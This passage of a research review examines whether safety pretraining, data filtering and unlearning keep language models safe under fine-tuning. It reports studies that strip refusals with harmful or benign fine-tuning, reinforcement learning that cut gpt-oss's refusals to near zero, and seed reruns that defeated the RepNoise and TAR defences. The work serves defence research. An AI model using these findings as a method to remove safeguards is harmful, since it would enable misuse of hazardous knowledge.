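| Nowhere | 65.15% |
| Pretraining only | 57.58% |
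| Post-training only | 18.18% |
| Both | 6.36% |

Adding verdicts only in post-training gave most of the improvement, and adding them in pretraining as well cut the remaining attack success rate by about two-thirds. But SRP also practised writing verdicts on far more text than the model that learned them only in post-training, so the comparison can't show whether the early start helped or just the extra practice.

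A separate group, Minder, Moskvretskii and colleagues, tried longer judgements in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They added first-person moral reflections to 10% of the pretraining documents, which reduced the average ASR on five jailbreak benchmarks (tests that use manipulated prompts) by 63%, to 1.7%. In a later summary, their laboratory, EPFL DLAB in Switzerland, reports that models with 3 billion weights took fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining than when the same data appeared only at the end. This supports starting early, but the jailbreak and moral dilemma tests don't show whether the improvements would survive fine-tuning.

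### Can a more useful verdict last longer?

Li and colleagues also tried to make the verdicts harder to forget. In this variant, each verdict came with a hint of about 15 words, written by a larger model (GPT-oss-safeguard-20B), on what the next passage would say. The researchers hoped the model being trained would come to rely on its hints to predict the text, so that fine-tuning couldn't remove the verdicts without also making the model worse at writing.

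The hints worked well before fine-tuning. When the researchers started the harmful answer for the model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.30%. But after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K without verdicts, the ASR on direct harmful requests rose from 0.00% to 33.50%.

The hints did not keep the model safe, and it is unclear whether they slowed the loss of safety. Both versions of the paper report 33.50% with the hints, but the figure for plain SRP after benign fine-tuning without precautions is 41.42% in the first version and 20.75% in the second. The hints appear slightly helpful compared with the first figure and harmful compared with the second.

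Their failure is understandable, because a hint can help a model predict the next passage of a web page, but the model may not need one to write a short mathematics solution. GSM8K's training answers contain neither hints nor verdicts, so fine-tuning rewards the model for solving the problem without them.

### A small world with a clear definition of harm

Real text makes it hard to trace where a harmful answer came from. Li and colleagues therefore built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of fictional drugs and their effects, in which they decided exactly what each model read. The simpler of its two tasks has 10,000 drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some of them unsafe. A drug can cause an outcome alone or in combination with another drug. Templates turn these links into many differently worded sentences, which fall into four types:

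| Data type | Example | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-safe | Drug A lowers blood pressure. | No |
| Forward-unsafe | Drug B causes heart failure. | No |
| Reverse-safe | To lower blood pressure, use drug A. | No |
| Reverse-unsafe | To cause heart failure, use drug B. | Yes |

Forward statements go from a drug to its effect. They count as harmless even when the effect is bad, because patients and doctors need to know about side effects. Reverse-unsafe statements count as harmful because they start from an injury and give the means to cause it.

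The models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then post-trained to refuse reverse-unsafe questions. Next, the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless examples from the same world. An answer counted towards the attack success rate (ASR) only if it named a drug that caused the outcome. A random guess would be right well under 1% of the time, so a high ASR shows that the model had the harmful knowledge and would share it.

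One model was pretrained without any reverse-unsafe statements, which go from an injury back to the drug that causes it, yet its attack success rate after benign fine-tuning was 43.2%. Forward-unsafe statements had taught it which drugs cause which injuries, and reverse-safe statements had taught it how to get from an effect back to a drug. It could answer the harmful questions by combining the two, so filtering out the reverse-unsafe statements had not removed its ability to produce them.

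Rewriting did even worse, at 62.0%. The rewritten statements described the unsafe outcome as dangerous but still connected it to the drug. The order was the opposite with SafeLM, where rewritten pages lowered the ASR and filtering alone seemed to raise it. The scoring may explain the difference. MedSafetyWorld's test requires a correct answer, so leaving facts in the corpus worsens the result, while SafeLM's tests measured whether the model complied. MedSafetyWorld also added warnings with templates, which is much cruder than SafeLM's rewriting.

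A stricter filter removed every mention of an unsafe outcome, including the forward statements. This brought the ASR close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Much of that loss was inevitable because some of those questions were about side effects, which the model had never read about. If a third of the questions were about side effects and the model got them all wrong, accuracy would have fallen to about 49% even with no change on the rest.

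SRP used the same data as the first filter, with verdicts added. After benign fine-tuning, its attack success rate was 2.2%, and its accuracy on harmless questions was 75.00%. The SRP model therefore kept the knowledge of side effects that the stricter filter had removed, but rarely used it for harm.

The comparison probably overstates SRP's advantage over filtering. According to the first version of the paper, the 2.2% result came from fine-tuning data that included original post-training examples. If the fine-tuning data for the filtered and rewritten models lacked such examples, some of the difference came from including them. SRP may also have provided better information about harm, since verdicts during pretraining could teach the model which outcomes are unsafe, while the filtered model had to learn this from refusals in post-training.

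A fairer comparison is with a model that learned verdicts only in post-training and received the same mixed-in examples. Its ASR after benign fine-tuning was 33.0%, so adding verdicts in pretraining lowered ASR by about 31 points. When verdicts were added to all the fine-tuning data instead, pretraining made a smaller difference, lowering ASR from 6.4% to 0.0%. Pretraining mattered more in MedSafetyWorld than in the GSM8K tests, where both kinds of model stayed below 1% with the same additions to the fine-tuning data.

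How similar the fine-tuning data was to the harmful questions might explain that, but the paper contradicts itself about the data. According to its description of the evaluation, the researchers used safe examples in the reverse direction, but according to its description of the data construction, they used forward examples, in which two drugs together lead to an outcome. They trained on 5,000 examples for three epochs at batch size 64, or about 234 steps.

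If the examples were reverse-safe, those steps trained the models to name drugs that cause a given outcome, which is the information needed to answer a harmful question. A large loss of safety would then be unsurprising, and SRP's 2.2% would be impressive. If the examples were forward, the training was less like the harmful questions, and the filtered model's 43.2% would be stronger evidence that unrelated harmless data can undo refusals.

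## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining last longer?

The filtered model in MedSafetyWorld could still answer harmful questions because it could infer the missing facts from other sentences in its corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from a real corpus. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers about the subject for up to 10,000 steps. The models learned some of what they had missed but still scored below a model trained on an unfiltered corpus. This is a large improvement over post-training defences, which fine-tuning usually undoes within a few hundred steps. Later results are more mixed. Depending on the test, filtered models needed anywhere from about 100,000 to 92 million tokens on the missing subject to catch up.

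### Not knowing and not being willing

A model may fail to give a dangerous answer because it doesn't know the answer or because it has learned to refuse. Removing refusals takes little data; 330 examples were enough for SafeLM. Adding missing knowledge is harder because learning one fact rarely teaches the model another. An attacker needs text that covers the subject and enough training for the model to learn it.

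A low test score can reflect either refusal or missing knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous it could become. The released model scored zero on one biology benchmark with written answers because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. The training probably taught it some biology too, but the zero was clearly a poor measure of what the released model knew.

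The attack success rate (ASR) mainly measures a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, so O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments instead measure the share of questions that a model answers correctly.

### How the filter worked

The corpus had about 410 million web documents, too many to check with a large model, so O'Brien and colleagues used a simple filter first and a more careful one only where needed. The first stage searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B had picked out of papers on the target subject. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The second stage used a small text classifier on the remaining documents and removed those it classified as being about the subject. Building the filter and running both stages on the whole corpus would add 0.83% to the computation needed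 for training.

The two filtered models in the main experiments used these stages differently. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a test set that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets. The "weak" filter used the word list alone for the first 500 billion tokens and added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text.

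All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models reached that total by training on a little of their remaining text twice.

### What the models knew before fine-tuning

The test was WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge related to biological threats, which serves as a proxy for more dangerous material. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. But always choosing the longest option gives 46%, which makes the raw benchmark a poor test of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone.

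They also used a cloze version of the test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. A program measures the probability the model gives each answer, adjusts for length and picks the most probable one. This makes it much harder to guess by comparing the options. The last column of the table gives accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

| Corpus | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
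|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze test. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because they could still rule out some options. Their general knowledge barely declined, even though the strong filter removed a lot of harmless text.

The unfiltered model's score was also fairly low. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives

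$$k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

By this rough measure, the unfiltered model could answer about 15% of the cloze questions without guessing, the weakly filtered model 2% and the strongly filtered model none. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 46.3%, which corresponds to 28% on this measure. The filtered models therefore needed to gain fairly little knowledge to match the unfiltered model.

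### What happened over 10,000 steps

For the harmful fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues used the collection of papers that accompanies the benchmark. This was a demanding test because the benchmark's questions came from papers of this kind. They trained the models on two passes through the collection, 305 million tokens in all, with a batch size of 16 (roughly 30,500 tokens per step) and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They did four runs per model, two with full fine-tuning and two with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). An attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

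O'Brien and colleagues report that every model's score rose. The model with circuit breaking, the post-training defence that scrambles the processing of harmful text, started with scores about as low as the filtered models' but returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores rose more slowly and were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's at the end.

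The filtered models had therefore recovered only some of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data, and they call a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's. This definition is fairly generous, because the strongly filtered model could have climbed from 24.4% to 35% on the cloze test, closing almost 90% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, and still counted as resistant. The curves also average the four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one.

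The paper says that filtering outperformed post-training defences "by over an order of magnitude". That factor of ten refers to how long the defences lasted. Fine-tuning had undone earlier ones within several hundred steps or fewer, while the filtered models still hadn't caught up with unfiltered ones after 10,000. The difference in attack size was smaller. The longest earlier attack, by Łucki and colleagues in 2024, lasted nearly a third as many steps. Multiplying steps by batch size gives 160,000 examples for the new attack and at most 64,000 for any earlier one.

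Even so, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They suggest that good data may be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the attacker's costs in this experiment, because it includes work on other subjects and writing the questions, neither of which an attacker needs. The papers also came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

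### Harmless text did not bring the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The new text had nothing to do with biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models' weights.

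This is a much better result than SafeLM's, where fine-tuning on mathematics disrupted the refusals that suppressed behaviour the model had already learned. A model that never learned the biology can't reveal it when its refusals are disrupted. Filtering therefore looks like the more dependable protection against this kind of knowledge when someone fine-tunes an open model for an ordinary purpose.

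However, WikiText has little to do with biology. A university that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own biology course might unintentionally restore some of the missing knowledge, and the experiment doesn't test this.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the user provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the questions, and the filtered models scored near chance. In the open-book version, the models also saw the abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

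Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This is probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, so the filtered model can then process the text normally.

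In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that this limitation might matter little, since a person who has the right text can read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed position in a forum post, pointing out that AI agents now greatly help even people who already know the subject, for example by running experiments around the clock. O'Brien writes that filtering alone is not enough for open models and worries that the original paper was too optimistic.

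The same limitation can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could filter the knowledge out of the model and give trusted researchers access to a database that adds it to the prompt.

### How much text does it take to catch up?

O'Brien and colleagues stopped fine-tuning before their filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones. Other researchers have continued until the models caught up, but they used smaller models and broader, harmless subjects in place of dangerous knowledge.

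In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep biology out of a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their own method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves some of the model's weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology can change only those weights, which the developers set to zero when training ends.

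Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to keep medicine out of models trained on educational web pages. They filtered out 20% of the text and, in some models, also trained against the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made medical text less likely. In its simplest form, this is the usual update with the sign reversed:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L(\theta;B_F)$$

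Here *B*F is a batch of the removed medical documents, η is the current learning rate, and *c*, which was 3 for the largest model, sets the strength of the push.

Both groups then fine-tuned their models on the missing subject until they predicted text about it as well as a model with unfiltered pretraining. Both also tested RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove knowledge after pretraining by pushing the model's internal activations for the unwanted subject towards a random pattern.

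| Experiment | Defence | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million weights | RMU | 13 million |
| | Weak filter | 85 million |
| | Strict filter | 92 million |
| | Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1.03 billion weights | Filter | 0.10 million |
| | Filter, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Filter on individual tokens | 0.23 million |
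| | Filter plus training against the subject | 2.09 million |

The results for filtering differ by a factor of more than 800. In the second experiment, the filtered model caught up after training on about a novel's worth of text. That is between three and four training steps in O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

Much of the difference probably arises because the studies measured "catching up" differently. The unfiltered model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, so a filtered model had to predict biology text well to match it. Glarou and Jaggi measured prediction on PubMed papers, but their unfiltered model had trained mainly on web pages. A filtered model could partly catch up by learning the style and vocabulary of research papers, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues' test required correct answers, so style would have helped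 less, which may be why the effect of their filtering seemed to last so much longer.

Training against the subject made the largest model about 20 times harder to fine-tune than filtering alone did, and the smallest, with 113 million weights, three times harder. The method slightly worsened the largest model's predictions of general text and did more harm to its biology, the neighbouring subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to go beyond filtering in a different way, by adding documents full of false biology to the last stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing benefit and sometimes raised the biology scores. Making true text less likely may work better than teaching false text, though the two experiments differ too much to settle this. And 2.09 million tokens is still less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

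Shilov and colleagues also tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text, the model learned much more Spanish. Selective Gradient Masking was less sensitive to such mistakes, but in the Wikipedia experiment it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

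In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also kept medicine out of pretraining for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their preferred method filters individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. In one version, these tokens stay in the model's input, but it isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

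Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. When placeholders replaced the filtered text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

This factor describes the model before fine-tuning, and the gain in durability was much smaller. To catch up on medical text, the largest model with placeholders needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model that had gone through RMU. The model that could read the medical tokens without learning to predict them needed three times as many, and the model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. Larger filtered models start further behind, but Rathi and Radford also found that an attacker needs a smaller fraction of the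 pretraining compute to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

Filtering's lead over unlearning varies widely. Filtering lasted 1.5 to 13 times as long in Rathi and Radford's experiments and about 7 times as long in Shilov and colleagues'. Glarou and Jaggi found that RMU lasted slightly longer than filtering, but they had applied RMU to an already filtered model.

An attacker who obtains the removed data may be able to undo filtering completely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Its filtered model was pretrained without data on viral proteins. After fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other data, it still did worse on viral proteins than an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning. The gap was 0.063 on a scale where 1 means the model ranks the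 proteins in exactly the right order. When the researchers trained the filtered model on the withheld data before fine-tuning, no measurable gap remained.

### Is missing knowledge really the reason?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the explanation for O'Brien and colleagues' result. Different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 give the same product. But fine-tuning adjusts the weights, so two models that behave identically can learn at different speeds. The researchers prove that removing all information about the unwanted data doesn't guarantee slow relearning, and construct a simple model that contains no such information but still relearns the data in a single step.

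They then tested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had released by training them for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. Starting from the released weights, the filtered model reached 45.3% on held-out questions and the unfiltered model reached 60.0%. A change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its outputs unchanged raised its result to 54.0%. A similar change in the other direction lowered the unfiltered model's result to 42.7%.

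This is good evidence that the speed of relearning depends on more than what a model knows. Rosati and colleagues also suggest that safety pretraining may add little or no resistance once those other factors are taken into account, which seems too strong. Their main comparison is between a fast-learning version of the filtered model and the original version of the unfiltered model. An attacker could look for a faster version of either, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. Even in their comparison, the filtered model finished six points behind on held-out questions, although that gap is uncertain with three runs per model. The experiment also used plain gradient descent, and the theory doesn't carry over directly to the more elaborate methods most people use for fine-tuning.

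### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI ran the largest of these attacks on gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Rewarding the model for complying cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained it on biology tasks, with a web browser for looking things up.

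Fine-tuning made the model more capable, but not exceptional for its time. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by a single point on one of the company's four biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though its training had targeted that skill. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

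OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology sources. It is unclear whether this filtering caused the result, because there was no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison. The closest substitute was o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After the same training to reduce refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. One possible reason is that a large corpus usually repeats a fact many times, and half of the repetitions may be enough to learn it.

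### Does filtering protect knowledge but not willingness?

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering durably removes knowledge but not propensities, because precise facts come from a small part of the corpus. This would explain why their biology models resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps, while the "filtered" SafeLM variant they tested resisted a 1,218-step run only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart. It also fits OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss. OpenAI removed the model's refusals with little difficulty, but it remained below expert level on some biology tasks.

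Removing harmful pages seemed to make SafeLM's refusals slightly worse, but Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens improved refusals. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. They suggest that the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Harmful requests often use ordinary words, so unfamiliarity would be a poor guide to them. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford didn't test whether any of these refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

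The main weakness of the hypothesis is that no experiment here has compared knowledge and willingness in the same model. The biology models had 6.9 billion weights and no chat training, and were tested on whether they answered correctly, while the SafeLM variant had 1.7 billion weights and full refusal training, and was tested on whether it complied. The fine-tuning data also differed in amount and type. A cleaner experiment would be to teach refusals to a model whose pretraining data had been through the biology filter, fine-tune it on harmful examples, and measure every hundred steps how often it complied and how often its answers were correct.

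Knowledge is also less separate from general ability than the hypothesis implies, since a model may be able to work out missing facts, as the filtered model in MedSafetyWorld did. Real science is harder to infer than an artificial world of drugs and effects, and a model with 6.9 billion weights probably can't infer much of it. More capable models will be better at this and at using what they find in a search. For this reason, O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time, and wants developers of open models to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about the dangerous material when someone supplies it.

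## How much do the fine-tuning method and learning rate matter?

Fine-tuning on the same data can leave a model safe or unsafe, depending on the settings. After training on GSM8K's math problems, SafeLM's attack success rate (ASR) was 0.8% in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, at least 20.0% in *Safety Pretraining* and 56.00% in the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues. The lowest figure came from one epoch at a low learning rate, and the highest came from five epochs. The tests also differed in how they generated or scored answers, so the settings probably explain only part of this spread.

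It is hard to say more because the papers that introduced these pretraining methods omit many of their fine-tuning settings. Most of the evidence comes from models made safe after pretraining. In some of those models, fine-tuning with a different random seed or a slower start to training broke a defence that had looked durable.

### What low-rank fine-tuning changes

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix *W*. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves *W* fixed, learns two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

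$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *r* is the rank and α is a scaling constant, both chosen by the user. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, so *BA* has the same shape as *W*. The correction reduces the input to *r* numbers, then expands those into *d* outputs. *B* normally starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

Each attention matrix in SafeLM is 2,048 by 2,048, and full fine-tuning can change all 4,194,304 of its weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together have 65,536 weights, one sixty-fourth as many. The model has 24 layers with four such matrices in each, so training a *B* and *A* for all 96 matrices would add about 6.3 million weights, less than 0.4% of the model's 1.7 billion.

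Training fewer weights saves memory but doesn't necessarily protect refusals. Li and colleagues cite research finding that a single direction in a model's internal activations can control whether it refuses. The rank of an update limits how many independent changes training can make to a matrix, but not how large they are. A change along one direction requires only rank one, so rank 16 is more than enough.

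A learning rate also means something different under each method. Write *s* for α/*r*, η for the learning rate and *G* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. Because *B* starts at zero, the first step changes only *B*. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the resulting change to the whole matrix is

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,s^2\,G A^{\top}A$$

whereas full fine-tuning would change it by −η*G*. The factor *A*ᵀ*A* confines the change to *r* directions, and *s*² rescales it, so doubling α makes the first step four times as large. (Most fine-tuning uses more elaborate optimisers, with which the effect of α is weaker.) A paper that gives a learning rate for LoRA but not *r* and α therefore leaves the strength of the run unclear.

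### How far do the weights move?

Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs together limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, rescales the gradients so that each weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. A rough limit on how far one weight can travel is then

$$D=\bar{\eta}\cdot\frac{N E}{b}$$

where η̄ is the average learning rate, *N* the number of examples, *E* the number of epochs and *b* the batch size. The fraction is the number of steps. Doubling the learning rate or the epochs doubles *D*, and doubling the batch size halves it.

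The actual distance is shorter because the steps partly cancel out. They cancel more when batches are small, since each step depends more on which examples are in the batch. Later epochs usually add less distance than the first because, once the model fits the examples, the steps no longer point consistently in one direction.

*D* doesn't account for what the training data contains, so it is more useful for comparing runs on the same data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples for five steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a *D* of about 0.00025. Their Alpaca run took about 390 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which gives about 0.0078, or 31 times as much. The harmful run still did much more damage, because harmful examples directly train the model not to refuse.

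Most runs also change the learning rate during training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the rate rises over the first 3% of training, a phase called warm-up, and then falls along a cosine curve. If it ends at zero, the average rate over the run is half the stated peak.

### What the safety-pretraining papers report

The settings in the table come from the text of the papers, not from any code released with them. The GSM8K example counts are the approximate size of its training set.

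| Test | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Examples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining*, GSM8K | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 7,500 | Not stated |
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, GSM8K | Not stated | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Not stated | 7,500 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, GSM8K | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 7,500, plus about 30 originals | Several (5 in the first version) |
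| Li and colleagues, harmful requests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 330, plus about 30 originals | Several (20 in the first version) |
| Li and colleagues, MedSafetyWorld | Not stated | 1 × 10⁻³ | 64 | 5,000 | 3 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology papers | Full and low-rank | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 305 million tokens in all | 2 |

The original SafeLM paper provides the main evidence for durability under benign fine-tuning, but it gives none of the settings needed to repeat the run. Its follow-up gives more settings but omits the batch size for GSM8K, so the number of steps and *D* are uncertain. The follow-up used a batch size of 4 for instruction tuning and fine-tuned on four H100 processors. If it also used 4 examples per step for GSM8K, the run took about 1,875 steps and *D* was about 0.019. If each processor handled 4 examples at once, the batch size was 16, the run took about 470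 steps and *D* was about 0.005.

Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning for post-training, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 512, but they don't say whether the later fine-tuning used similar settings. The post-training learning rate is 25 times the one in the SafeLM follow-up. If they used anything close to it for five epochs of GSM8K, SafeLM's ASR of 56.00% would be less surprising.

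MedSafetyWorld used an even higher learning rate, 50 times the follow-up's. Small models generally tolerate higher rates, and these had only 135 million weights and were pretrained at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻³. But the benign run used a fifth of that peak, which is high for fine-tuning. Some of the safety lost in that experiment may therefore come from the learning rate rather than from what the filtered or rewritten corpus had taught the models. A second run at a lower rate would have tested this with little compute.

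### Is low-rank fine-tuning gentler?

O'Brien et al. is the only paper in the table that gives separate results for full and low-rank fine-tuning of a safety-pretrained model. Its main biology charts average two runs of each method together, which could hide a difference between the methods. But its appendix on models from SafeLM's developers reports the two methods separately after 1,218 steps of harmful training.

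The fine-tuning method made almost no difference there. Two models were each tested with no extra defence and with each of three defences, and the average StrongREJECT score (out of 1) was about 0.53 with full fine-tuning and 0.54 with LoRA. The largest gap in any of the eight pairs was 0.05, which could easily be chance with 250 test requests. LoRA can remove refusals from these models when the data is harmful and the run is long.

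The only direct evidence on benign fine-tuning comes from post-trained models, and it appears contradictory. Guo and colleagues found that training on 100 Alpaca examples broke refusals only under full fine-tuning, but LoRA weakened refusals in Orgad and colleagues' experiments with Dolly and in *RefusalGuard*'s with GSM8K.

The length of the runs may explain much of this. One epoch of Dolly contains about 15,000 examples, while five epochs over 100 examples total only 500. Perhaps LoRA takes longer to do the same damage at common settings. The data and models also differed, so a proper comparison would track both methods during training on the same model and dataset, with the learning rate tuned for each.

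The fine-tuning method and learning rate matter for judging safety pretraining because a very gentle run can make it look unnecessary. If a short LoRA run leaves an ordinary model's refusals intact, a safety-pretrained model can't show an advantage. At the other extreme, a harsh enough run may remove refusals from both. The advantage that SafeLM's developers found after fine-tuning on GSM8K comes from a single setup between these extremes, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell how gentle or harsh it was.

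### Learning rate and batch size in post-trained models

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran an early test of these settings on a post-trained model, Llama-2-7b-Chat. Their main Alpaca run followed the official recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. They then tried a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful.

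They suggest that larger and less stable updates pushed the model further from its safety training. This is plausible, but smaller batches also meant more updates, since one epoch takes eight times as many steps at batch size 16 as at 128. Separating the two effects would require varying the batch size while holding the number of steps constant. Under either explanation, a developer who trains for one epoch on a fixed dataset is less likely to damage refusals with a larger batch or a lower learning rate.

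The effect of more epochs depended on the data. With 100 harmful examples, the number of epochs made little difference. With the ten examples that contained nothing harmful but were written to weaken refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Testing only after three epochs would have made GPT-3.5 Turbo look fairly resistant. Llama's rate was 54.2% after three epochs, 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten.

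Some harmless datasets also erode refusals more than others, even when the settings are the same.

These results also matter for fine-tuning services. OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of epochs, so the company could keep the learning rate and batch size within a range it had tested. The developer of an open model can recommend settings but cannot enforce them.

### How small changes overturned claims of durability

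Some post-training defences are designed to withstand even harmful fine-tuning by someone who has the weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two of them. Neither involved safety pretraining, but both were originally tested in much the same way as SafeLM.

The first defence, Representation Noising (RepNoise), trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into something close to random noise. Its developers reported that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence. The second, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), makes a model unlearn dangerous knowledge and then trains it to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks. Its developers tested it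 against 28 attacks and claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

In both cases, repeating the original test was enough to cast doubt on the claim. The RepNoise test had always used the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers hadn't made an error, but they had measured only one run of a process that varies a lot.

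TAR showed the same pattern on the biology test WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. Its developers had reported that two of these three attacks failed completely and that the third restored accuracy to about 45%. But over five seeds, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

A simple calculation shows why repetition helps an attacker so much. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

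$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 83%. A defence that stops 70% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can try five times.

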